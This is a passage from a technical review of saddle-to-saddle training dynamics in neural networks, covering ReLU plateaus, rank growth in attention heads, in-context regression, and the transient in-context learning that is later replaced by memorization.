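A plateau of d⁵ steps may last longer than any practical training run, but it does eventually end. Some ReLU networks never leave a plateau, however long they train. With perpendicular inputs, this happens when some example starts with no active neuron of the right sign. Neurons that are inactive on an example receive no gradient from it, so the network never fits that example. On average, a network with 10 neurons fails to fit between five and six of 100 examples, and adding neurons solves the problem.

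*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a dataset of three points that a network can fail to fit, however many neurons it has. The points are close to x = −1, 0 and 1, with outputs close to 1, 0 and 1, and a constant second input provides the bias. Two ReLU neurons can fit this V shape. But if the initial scale is below a threshold that does not depend on the width, gradient flow converges to the least-squares line, which is close to the constant 2/3.

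This happens because every pair of inputs, with the constant included, has a positive dot product. A positive neuron that turns towards one point therefore also becomes active on the others. All positive neurons that start out active on at least one point end up active on all three and pointing in nearly the same direction. Together they act as a linear function on the training data, which then grows into the best linear fit.

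At that fit, the desired outputs minus the predictions are about 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. A positive neuron active only on the right-hand point would lower the loss, but none is left. Neurons with negative output weights can still point in other directions, but they cannot lower the loss. A negative neuron active only at one end lowers a prediction that is already too low. One active on the middle point and one end lowers the prediction at that end at least twice as much as in the middle, which cancels or outweighs the gain in the middle because the error there is only twice as large as at the end. One active on all three points only moves the linear fit away from its optimum.

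This result is consistent with a 2018 theorem by Chizat and Bach, which shows that infinitely wide networks reach the lowest possible loss under certain conditions, including either a smooth activation function or infinite data. The proof relies on the neurons continuing to cover every direction, and ReLU neurons can lose this coverage when they align.

Getting stuck can also improve predictions on new data. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies data whose outputs are a linear function of the inputs, plus noise. With enough examples, small neurons can settle in only two directions, which are nearly opposite. With perpendicular inputs, by contrast, the number of possible directions can grow exponentially with the number of examples. In the linear problem, the positive neurons settle in one direction and the negative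 neurons in the other, and each group learns a least-squares fit to its half of the data. The resulting function is almost linear, and the network never fits the noise, however wide it is or however long it trains.

The proof requires on the order of d³ log d examples, none of them in a region around the plane where the linear function is zero, and initial output weights at least twice as large as the input weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the last two conditions in an experiment with five-dimensional inputs and 10,000 neurons. With fewer than about 3,000 examples, the network fitted all the training data, and its test error was much higher than that of least squares. With more examples, it stopped close to the least-squares solution, with a test error close to the noise level. A few neurons remained out of alignment and fitted some individual points, which raised the test error slightly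 above that of least squares.

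## Transformers whose learned weights grow in rank

The two-layer networks above process one input vector at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of vectors called tokens and uses attention heads to combine information from different tokens. Attention heads can also learn in steps when their initial weights are small, but the proofs rely on strong simplifications and the evidence from ordinary transformers is indirect.

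### What can grow first in an attention head

Let X be a matrix with one token in each row. An attention head has four weight matrices, known as the key, query, value and output matrices, and computes

softmax(X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V W_Oᵀ.

The expression inside the softmax gives a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average the tokens. The value and output matrices then transform the average.

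The four matrices affect the head's output only through the key–query product W_K W_Qᵀ and the value–output product W_V W_Oᵀ, each of which resembles a two-layer linear network. While W_V W_Oᵀ is zero, the head outputs zero whatever its attention scores are, so changing W_K W_Qᵀ does not affect the loss. The key–query product therefore can't become large before the value–output product does.

### A theorem for diagonal weights

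In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) make the key, query, value and output matrices diagonal and train only the attention heads. If u lists the diagonal entries of every key and value matrix, and v lists the matching query and output entries, the transformer's output is a smooth function of the elementwise product u ⊙ v. A diagonal linear network is the special case in which this function is a weighted sum of the entries of u ⊙ v.

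Gradient flow has the same form as in that network, so u_i² − v_i² keeps its initial value and, near a saddle, u_i + v_i changes exponentially at rate g_i. Here g_i is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product u_i v_i.

Write the size of u_i + v_i as α^(b_i). The exponent b_i is 1 minus the running sum of slopes that determined the path of a diagonal linear network. It starts at 1, and the entry becomes active with a positive product when b_i reaches 0 and with a negative one when b_i reaches 2. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call the remaining wait the "time until active":

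(b_i − 1 + sgn(g_i)) / g_i.

An entry's wait is b_i/g_i if its slope is positive and (2 − b_i)/|g_i| if its slope is negative. The entry with the shortest wait causes the next jump.

Under three assumptions, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that as α goes to zero, the weights stay at one stationary point between jumps. Each plateau lasts a time of order ln(1/α), each jump takes a time that does not grow as α shrinks, and at most one new entry becomes nonzero per jump. In the transformer, a jump therefore raises the rank of W_K W_Qᵀ or W_V W_Oᵀ by at most one, in a single head of a single layer. (The paper prints W_Q for W_O in some places where it means the second product.)

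A head whose tokens are single numbers shows how this works. Suppose the sequence is very long and the tokens come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Let a be the product of the key and query weights and c the product of the value and output weights. For a token x, the softmax average is 1 + ax, so the head outputs c(1 + ax). If the desired output is 1 + x and the loss is half the average squared error, the rule gives this path:

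| Rescaled time | a | c | Output for token x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + x | 0 |

At the start, the slope in c is 2 and the slope in a is 0. After c jumps, the slope in a becomes 2, and the key and query weights take another half unit of time to grow. On the second plateau, the head averages all tokens equally and gives the same output everywhere. Once the head starts to use the scores, c falls from 2 to 1.

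### The three assumptions

Pesme and Flammarion could prove the whole path for diagonal linear networks because their loss is convex in the coefficients. With a softmax it is not, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues have to assume that training behaves well at each stage:

- **Separate jumps:** only one entry at a time finishes its wait. The two weights of each pair must also start with different sizes, and an entry that returns to zero must have a nonzero slope there.
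- **Strict minima:** each visited stationary point is a strict local minimum as long as only the active weights can move.
- **Robust jumps:** after a new entry becomes active, training reaches the same next point even if a small disturbance shifts the weights.

They tested these assumptions on a diagonal head that learned to imitate another diagonal head, using 1,000 random sequences of ten 50-dimensional tokens. As they lowered α from 0.1 to 10^-32, the jumps separated, and some steps were already visible at 0.01. No entry returned to zero. At α = 10^-32, they added noise to the active weights at five random times, and further training brought the weights back. Noise added just after a new entry had become active did not change the next stationary point either. These results show that the assumptions can hold, but they cover only one small task whose target has the same form as the model.

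### Rank growth in ordinary transformers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained transformers that meet none of the theorem's main conditions. The weight matrices were full, the initial weights were the usual size, all layers learned, and the optimizer was Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They trained vision transformers on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

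They measured stable rank instead of exact rank, because exact rank counts a tiny singular value as much as a large one. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has stable rank 20/16, or 1.25. Adding 100 more singular values of 0.1 raises its rank from 2 to 102, but its stable rank only to 1.31.

They applied this measure to the change in each product since the start of training. Ordinary initial weights are random matrices with many sizable singular values, which largely remain after training, so the trained matrices themselves need not have low rank. In the limit the theory describes, the initial weights vanish, so the change equals the trained weights.

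The stable rank of the change in the weights rose gradually in all four settings and stayed low compared with the rank of the initial weights. It increased more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers trained on the two CIFAR datasets with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam behaved similarly.

They varied the initial scale of a vision transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, by multiplying all the initial weights except the initial token mapping by the same factor. The learned change had low rank at every scale they tried. With smaller initial weights, it had a lower stable rank at the end of training, and its singular values grew more clearly one after another.

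### Why a rising rank does not prove that saddles caused it

These results agree with the theory, but a network can produce the same pattern without visiting any saddle. For example, the loss has no saddles when a single weight matrix learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs with variances 10 and 1. If the matrix starts at zero, the weight for the first input is ten times the weight for the second early in training, so the stable rank is 1.01. The stable rank then rises smoothly to 2.

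The effect of the initial scale also has an alternative explanation. If the single matrix starts from large random weights, training has to remove them, so the total change has high rank. Stronger evidence for saddle-to-saddle dynamics would be a gradient that nearly vanishes before each new singular value grows. In their curves for ordinary transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues average the stable rank over all heads in a layer, which can hide separate jumps in individual heads.

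The theorem also assumes diagonal weight matrices and small initial weights, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues name as clear limits. They note that the proof requires gradient flow and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU but not GeLU. A less obvious problem is that losses with exponential tails can violate the theorem's assumption of strict minima. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, can keep falling as the outputs grow, so the weights may never converge to a finite point. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, might solve this, but all their experiments with ordinary transformers used cross-entropy without it.

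*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) tracks the effective rank of whole attention kernels, including the initial weights, in a 355-million-parameter language model with a modified form of attention. In the first layer, this rank fell from about 100 at step 1,000 to 4.58 at step 4,000. The share of layers with rank 5 or less then rose from 50% to 92%. The rank of the learned change could still have risen, because the kernels were close to their random initial values at step 1,000. As training replaces a random matrix with a structured one, the rank of the whole can fall while the rank of the learned part rises.

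### Saddles in a transformer with full matrices

For a small transformer with full weight matrices, we can identify some of the saddles directly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, study one attention layer that predicts the next token in a random sequence. The next token either repeats the current one or comes from a fixed distribution in which one token is much more frequent than the others. Training proceeds as follows:

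1. The token embeddings and the output matrix grow from zero and each approach rank 1, while the key and query weights stay small.
2. The weights approach a second saddle, where the network predicts each token's overall frequency and ignores the context. Only the key and query weights can leave this saddle. They grow exponentially, and every token starts to attend mainly to the most frequent one.
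3. The embeddings of the frequent token and the rarer ones move in opposite directions, which weakens this attention pattern.
4. Small differences in frequency between the rarer tokens let a new embedding direction grow, so the rank increases.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) earlier found the same order for the first two steps in a linearized transformer, where the key and query matrices also stay nearly still until a second stage. If the rarer tokens are all equally frequent, the linearized dynamics have no force to start the fourth step. A frequency difference of size δ creates a growth rate of order δ, so tokens with nearly equal frequencies take much longer to separate.

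In an experiment with four tokens of frequencies 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550. The rarer tokens then attended to it less, and a similar cycle followed for the second most frequent token. In the same small model, attention to frequent tokens also rose and fell on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Chen and colleagues analyze the dynamics near each critical point, but rely on experiments for the claim that training moves from the first saddle to the second. Their theory covers one layer with one head and no normalization.

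Different attention heads can also learn different parts of a task one after another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), several heads learn to use three earlier positions in the sequence, one position at a time. While the third head still attends partly to the first position, the first head develops a negative response that cancels the resulting error. This response fades as the third head's attention moves away from that position. The theorems require only that the initial values be in a certain order, not that the initial weights be vanishingly small.

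### In-context regression with linear attention

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) studies it with linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = w · x_n, followed by a query x_q, and the correct answer is w · x_q. The vector w changes with every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

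Linear attention leaves out the softmax. It is still nonlinear in the prompt, because it multiplies tokens together. Let β be the average of y_n x_n over the pairs. If each head stores its key and query matrices merged into a single matrix U_i, and v_i is its value weight, the prediction is

Σ v_i βᵀU_i x_q.

This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of each entry of β with each entry of x_q. Because the network has a single output, only one direction can grow from zero, and zero is the only saddle. The loss stays flat for a time of order ln(1/α) and then drops abruptly once, and training ends at a solution close to least-squares regression.

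Ordinary transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector k_i and one query vector q_i, and the prediction becomes

Σ v_i (k_i · β)(q_i · x_q).

With enough heads, this model can compute the same functions as the merged one, but it has many more saddles. If the inputs have D dimensions, each subset of their D principal directions gives a stationary function, so there are 2^D of them. Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of these, adding one direction at a time from the largest input variance to the smallest.

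On the plateau after m drops, the model performs principal component regression. It keeps only the part of the query along the m directions with the largest variance and applies the regression to that part. Zhang and colleagues simulated four dimensions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives the following losses, which matched the plateaus of six random starts:

| Directions in use | Loss with 31 examples per prompt | Loss with very long prompts |
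|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

Learning a new direction can make the model's answer to a particular prompt worse. Suppose w is 1 along the first direction and −2 along the second, and the query is 1 along both. The correct answer is −1. With very long prompts, the model predicts 0 at first, then 1, then −1.

### Why these plateaus are longer

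Each head in the separate model multiplies three small factors. When a head learns a direction with variance λ, its key and query vectors turn towards that direction, and the three factors grow together. With very long prompts, the value weight v then follows

dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³v⁵.

While v is small, this equation describes the chain of three small weights from the section on deeper networks. The plateau lasts about 1/(λ²v0), where v0 is the value weight when the plateau begins, so its length is of order 1/α instead of ln(1/α). The factor 1/λ² is 16 times larger for a variance of 0.1 than for 0.4, and later plateaus were longer in the simulations. Zhang and colleagues derive the equation from an assumed form of the weights and do not prove that the full dynamics reduce to it, but its solutions agree closely with their simulations.

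The theorem for diagonal heads gives logarithmic waits only when at least one slope at zero is nonzero. In the one-number example, an equal average of the tokens helped with the task, so the value and output weights could grow on their own. In this regression task, a head needs its key, query and value weights together to lower the loss, so all of these slopes are zero.

Because the wait is proportional to 1/v0, halving v0 doubles it, whereas in a two-layer network halving v0 only adds a constant. Random differences between heads therefore matter more, and separate plateaus can appear even when two directions have equal variance. Zhang and colleagues observed this with variances 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, although some random initializations skipped plateaus.

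In practice, attention heads have several key–query pairs that share the head's value weights. In the linear model, once the first pair has grown, the shared value weight is large and only the key and query weights of the remaining pairs are still small, so those pairs grow much faster. With eight input dimensions, one pair per head produced eight plateaus, two pairs produced four clear ones, and four pairs produced two. Larger initial weights shortened all the plateaus, and at the largest scale the loss decayed exponentially without an initial plateau.

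In simulations that added the softmax back, the loss still dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate rank-one matrices. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which studied the same kind of task, found that trained softmax heads end up with diagonal key–query patterns. This makes diagonal matrices a more plausible simplification for regression, but it does not show that the matrices are diagonal throughout training.

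### Mixed tasks can shorten the first plateau

The choice of training tasks also affects the wait. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, compare two ways of drawing w from the same set of directions. A single task type uses all the directions equally. A mixture draws half of the vectors from one subset of directions and half from another, overlapping subset.

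In the mixture, the shared directions appear twice as often, so their weights grow at twice the rate. One value weight serves all directions in this model. The shared directions therefore need a time of order 1/α, and by the time they have grown, the others need only a further time of order ln(1/α). If κ is the fraction of all directions that both subsets contain, the growth time for the mixture divided by that for the single task type is approximately

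(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ).

The paper defines κ with a different denominator, but its formulas for the two growth times lead to this definition. The saving is largest, about 17%, when κ is about 0.17. With six shared directions out of ten, it is about 10%. If the subsets do not overlap, there is no saving. The calculation assumes equal total variance in both cases, very small initial weights proportional to the identity matrix, and an approximate relation between the two groups of directions. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 models also left the plateau sooner when trained on overlapping task types.

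In all these regression tasks, w changes from prompt to prompt, so memorizing one value doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues also trained the merged model on data in which some prompts shared the same w. The model learned both to use the examples in the prompt and to store the repeated w in its weights. The training loss just after the first drop was lower when more prompts shared that w.

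## Transformers that replace a general method with a memorized one

If a transformer sees only a limited set of task vectors during training, it can memorize them. With a moderate number of vectors, the network first learns a regression method that works for any task, then replaces it with one that works only for the memorized tasks. Its ability to solve new tasks rises and then falls, while its loss on the training tasks decreases. Several groups have observed this, but it is uncertain whether the network is near a saddle while it can solve new tasks.

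### Two ways to estimate the task

The task is the in-context regression from the previous section, except that each y includes noise of variance σ² and w comes from a fixed list of M vectors drawn from a normal distribution before training. The model predicts every y in the prompt from the pairs before it.

Ridge regression ignores the list. It is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate of w towards zero. If the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and Y holds their outputs, the estimate is

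(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

The competing method is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the M vectors on the list, weighting each in proportion to e^(−E/(2σ²)), where E is that vector's summed squared error on the pairs so far.

Suppose x is a single number, the list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.125. Given the single pair (x, y) = (1, 0.5), ridge estimates w as 0.44 and dMMSE estimates it as 0.999. If the prompt's task is on the list, dMMSE is almost certainly right. If the prompt comes from a new task with w = 0.5, ridge is close and dMMSE is off by a factor of two. With 16 copies of the same pair, ridge's estimate rises to 0.496, while dMMSE's stays near 1.

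For any finite M, dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as M grows, because a longer list covers the possible vectors more densely.

### Ridge regression appears and disappears

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 task vectors, and on unlimited tasks. The inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt had 16 input-output pairs. Training lasted 150,000 steps with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay.

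Carroll and colleagues tested each network on new tasks throughout training. For M from 16 to 128, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge and then rose to that of dMMSE. They call this transient ridge. Panwar and colleagues noticed the same pattern in 2024.

| Vectors on the list | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Method at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
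| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |

With 6 or 8 vectors, the loss on new tasks dipped only partway towards that of ridge regression. With 362 or more, it reached that level and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues tracked how the networks moved between the two methods by comparing their predictions instead of their weights. They saved each network at 2,203 points in training and ran every saved copy on the same 512 sequences, all from a task that appears on every list, which gave 8,192 predictions per copy. They then combined the copies' predictions from all runs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these sets of predictions vary most.

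The first direction mostly tracks progress on the shared task. The second tracks the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although the analysis did not include either ideal method. For small M, the path runs straight to dMMSE. As M grows, the path bends further towards ridge before turning back towards dMMSE. Above the threshold, it ends at ridge.

These two directions capture only 27.5% of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce turning points even for random walks. Carroll and colleagues treat the turning point as real because it coincides with the lowest loss on new tasks. The path shows which function a network approaches, but not whether the gradient vanishes there.

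### The local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch by a difference in complexity, which they measure with the local learning coefficient, λ. This coefficient describes the region of weights around a minimum of the loss where the loss is at most ε higher than at the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

For a single weight with loss w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The two-weight network from the start of the report has a curve of minima, where uv = s. Only movement across the curve raises the loss, so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that must have precise values in a solution.

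In a large network, Carroll and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run a noisy version of gradient descent from the trained weights, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to where they started, and multiply the average rise in loss by a constant.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. After n samples, the probability that the theory assigns to the region around a solution with loss L and coefficient λ depends mainly on

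nL + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest value is the most probable. Since n grows faster than ln n, complexity matters most at first and loss matters most later. Suppose ridge has a loss 0.01 higher than dMMSE and a coefficient 20 lower. Ridge is then more probable until n reaches about 19,800. If the loss difference is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 42,600.

Carroll and colleagues expect training to behave similarly. With a short list, dMMSE has lower loss and lower complexity than ridge, so the network should learn dMMSE directly. With a longer list, dMMSE is more complex than ridge and only slightly more accurate, so the network should learn ridge first and switch to dMMSE later in training when M is larger.

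Their measurements partly support this. The loss difference shrinks as M grows, and the estimated coefficient of the networks that end near dMMSE rises with M and passes ridge's coefficient near the value of M where transience begins. But it stops rising above M = 32, even though memorizing more vectors should require more complexity. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate dMMSE. For some values of M, the coefficient also spikes during training near the step with the lowest loss on new tasks, but for larger values the spike is weak or missing.

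The theory also predicts that every network with a finite list will eventually stop using ridge regression, yet those with 362 or more vectors did not. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility in the weights as possible explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may be part of the reason.

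### How a saddle account would differ

The formula describes Bayesian inference, not how gradient descent gets from ridge to dMMSE. Under the formula, both solutions are local minima, so noise from the random batches would have to push the weights out of ridge. If ridge is instead a saddle, the weights can leave without noise. Another possibility is that the gradient at ridge is small but not zero, in which case the weights drift past without stopping.

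The squared-error loss tells us what the gradient must be. Given the pairs so far, the dMMSE prediction is the average correct answer, so at weights that compute ridge exactly, the gradient is the average over training prompts of

2 × (ridge prediction − dMMSE prediction) × (slope of the prediction in the weights).

This is zero only if no small change in the weights moves the predictions towards dMMSE on average. That could happen if memorization requires several tiny weights to grow together, as in the attention heads of the previous section. But the difference between the two predictions shrinks as M grows, so the gradient can be small even where there is no saddle, and Carroll and colleagues did not measure it.

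Changing the initial scale would be a better test. If ridge is a saddle, smaller initial weights should leave the memorizing weights smaller when the network reaches ridge, so the network should get closer to ridge and stay there longer. The complexity formula does not include the initial weights. Carroll and colleagues started every run from the same weights, at their software's default scale, so their results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

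The timing in their experiments does not decide the question either. A saddle account also predicts a later departure for larger M, because memorization lowers the loss less when M is larger and the memorizing weights grow more slowly. The step counts in the table are a poor measure of time, because the learning rate was still rising during the first 50,000 steps. The turn for M = 128 comes after 5.7 times as many steps as for M = 16, but the sum of the learning rates over those steps is about 33 times as large.

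Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a quantitative formula. They describe a network's prediction as a mixture of the two methods, with a share p for the memorizing one. After t training steps,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γt^c ΔL − C,

where ΔL is the loss difference, C is the difference in complexity, and c is below 1. They estimate complexity from how far standard compression programs can shrink the code and data for each method. With three fitted constants, the formula explained about 97% of the variation in the predictions of regression transformers. It also correctly predicted that the time until the switch grows faster than in proportion to M.

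This close fit does not rule out a saddle. In the two-weight network, ln(a/(s − a)) also starts negative and rises steadily, but in proportion to t instead of t^c. Both equations give an S-shaped replacement. The delay comes from the initial weights in the two-weight network and from complexity in the other model, so varying M alone cannot distinguish them. However, Wurgaft and colleagues also found that in a simpler task, predicting draws from urns, networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorizing method even when there were many urns. This suggests a gentle slope rather than a saddle, although growth away from a saddle also begins slowly.

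### Plateaus that are almost saddles

Two papers directly calculate the gradient on the plateau before the general method appears. In both, the starting point is nearly a saddle, with a small constant push away from it.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, study prompts of N labeled items followed by an unlabeled copy of one of them. In their simplified model, one number sets how sharply an attention head focuses on the matching item, and another sets how strongly it copies the label. If every prompt contains equally many labels of each kind, the point where both numbers are zero is an exact saddle. If the labels are random, the more common label in a prompt is slightly more likely to be correct. This gives the copying strength a gradient of order 1/N, which is enough to guide the network towards the general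 method. The time needed to learn this method depends exponentially on the initial values of the two numbers. This result does not address how the ability fades.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. The networks first predict from the overall frequency of each state, then abruptly learn to count which states follow which. In a rough calculation, the earlier solution is a saddle, because the loss depends on two attention parameters only through their product. A more careful calculation includes gradients of order 1/N and (ln N)/N for sequences of length N. Because of these gradients, the parameters grow linearly rather than exponentially in time, and the plateau lasts a time of order N/ln N. Simulations of a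 simplified transformer confirmed this. When Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation that produces one of the gradients, the corresponding parameter grew as t² instead. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss can therefore occur without an exact saddle.

For K between about 94 and 7,000, the networks later switch from counting to memorizing the chains. The training loss declines gradually in the meantime, and the time it takes to fall below the loss of the best general method grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², apart from an offset. The lower threshold, about 94, depends on which method develops first. Slowing only the counting circuit roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the memorizing circuit the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. These experiments support a race between circuits, but they concern whether the network reaches the general method at all.

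In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the training of a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. The tasks were unlimited, so there was no list to memorize. In the first 1,000 steps, the transformer learned to predict zero, the best answer that ignores the examples, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. The zero prediction is also the first solution that linear attention visits. But Hoogland and colleagues place the stage boundaries where the estimated learning coefficient briefly stops changing, which does not require a flat loss or a zero gradient. The coefficient is strictly defined only at minima. Near a saddle, sampling can find weights with lower loss, which pulls the estimate down and can make it negative.

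From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the coefficient fell as many of the network's normalization weights went to zero. The network kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. It therefore lost an ability while becoming simpler by this measure, whereas networks usually become more complex in saddle-to-saddle dynamics and in the account of transient ridge.

### In-context learning that fades in classification

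Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed report of fading in-context learning, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Every prompt contained labeled examples of the correct class, but each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it. To test copying, they gave familiar characters new labels at random. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined gradually over as many as 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling.

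Slow competition between circuits explains a steadily falling loss more easily than a stop at a saddle does. With cross-entropy loss, even correct predictions leave a small error, so a memorizing circuit still receives a small gradient when copying works. Wider networks lost the copying ability more slowly, which fits the idea that the circuits compete for limited space. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the fading in their own model to a penalty on the attention weights, but Singh and colleagues observed fading without any penalty, and in their networks a moderate penalty on all the weights appeared to prevent it.

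Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, later examined the two circuits more closely, using a two-layer network without feedforward layers, 12,800 classes and two labeled examples per prompt. The final strategy was partly memorized. The network output the character's usual label from memory, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the balance between them shifted gradually. The second layer hardly changed during the shift, but the attention heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

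When Singh and colleagues blocked attention to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the later strategy formed on almost the same schedule. In-context learning is therefore not a necessary step towards that strategy. It could still be a saddle, because a network can visit saddles that it does not need. In the two-feature regression example from the section on diagonal networks, the solution that uses only the first feature is a saddle, but removing that feature makes the second coefficient switch on earlier, at time 12.5 instead of 13.3.

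The long overlap is stronger evidence for gradual competition, but these networks started with initial weights of ordinary size, and saddle-to-saddle steps can also overlap under those conditions. In another test, Singh and colleagues made the matching example in the prompt identical to the image to be labeled, which makes copying more accurate. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. This shows that the fading depends on the later strategy having a lower loss, which both accounts require.

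## What the visited solutions have in common

The earlier sections described a rank-one matrix, a least-squares fit to a few features, a ReLU function with a single kink, and an attention layer that uses one head. Although these solutions look quite different, Zhang and colleagues' paper on simplicity bias describes each as one that a smaller network of the same architecture could compute. The large network lingers near each solution because the smaller network's zero-gradient points correspond to zero-gradient points of the large network.

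The account covers any layer that adds up the outputs of similar units. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides across the input) in a convolutional layer, and a head in an attention layer. Each unit has input weights u and output weights v, and it adds φ(x; u)v to the layer's output. For an attention head, u contains the key and query weights.

### Splitting one neuron into two

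Suppose a two-layer network is at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and one of its hidden neurons adds vφ(u · x) to the output. We can replace this neuron with two copies that have the same input weights u and the output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. Together the copies still add vφ(u · x), so the network computes the same function.

The gradient is still zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to a copy's output weight depends only on φ(u · x) and the network's errors, which have not changed, so it remains zero. The derivative with respect to a copy's input weights is its output weight times a vector that is the same for both copies. For the two copies, this gives λ and 1 − λ times the original neuron's derivative, which was zero.

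Because λ can be any number, a stationary point of the narrow network becomes a line of stationary points in the wider network. Fukumizu and Amari proved this for two-layer networks, and *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the result to deep networks.

Now suppose the narrow network is at a strict minimum but does not fit the data. The wider network can do better only if the two copies move apart. Shift the first copy's input weights by (1 − λ)d and the second's by −λd. To first order, the effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

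½λ(1 − λ) dᵀAd,

where A is the sum over training examples of v e φ″(u · x) xxᵀ, and e is the slope of the loss in the network's output. If dᵀAd is positive for every d, the loss rises for λ between 0 and 1 and falls for λ outside this range. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the points between 0 and 1 are then local minima and all the others are saddles. If dᵀAd is always negative, the two groups swap places, and if its sign depends on d, the whole line consists of saddles.

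A line with both local minima and saddles can itself cause a plateau. Training on one example at a time pulls the weights towards the local minima. Random fluctuations then move the weights along the line, without changing the function, until the weights reach the saddles and escape.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) classifies the points produced by splitting a neuron into any number of copies. If dᵀAd is always positive, a point is a local minimum only when every copy gets a positive share of the output weight. If dᵀAd is always negative, a local minimum requires exactly one positive share, with the rest negative. Splitting a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles.

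ReLU networks can behave differently. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, proved that a minimum remains a minimum if the added ReLU neurons are inactive on all training examples. These neurons receive no gradient, so training cannot use them to leave the minimum. Embedding a small network's solution in a wider network therefore guarantees a stationary point, but training may be unable to leave it.

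### Relationships between units that training preserves

An invariant manifold is a smooth set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. For example, if two units have equal weights, they also have equal gradients, so their weights stay equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that three other relationships persist if the units respond to their input weights in the right way.

| Relationship | Requirement | Networks that visited such saddles |
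|---|---|---|
| Two units are equal | None | None of the six |
| A unit's weights are all zero | Zero input weights give zero output | Linear attention, quadratic |
| Two units are proportional | Doubling the input weights doubles the output | ReLU, fully connected and convolutional |
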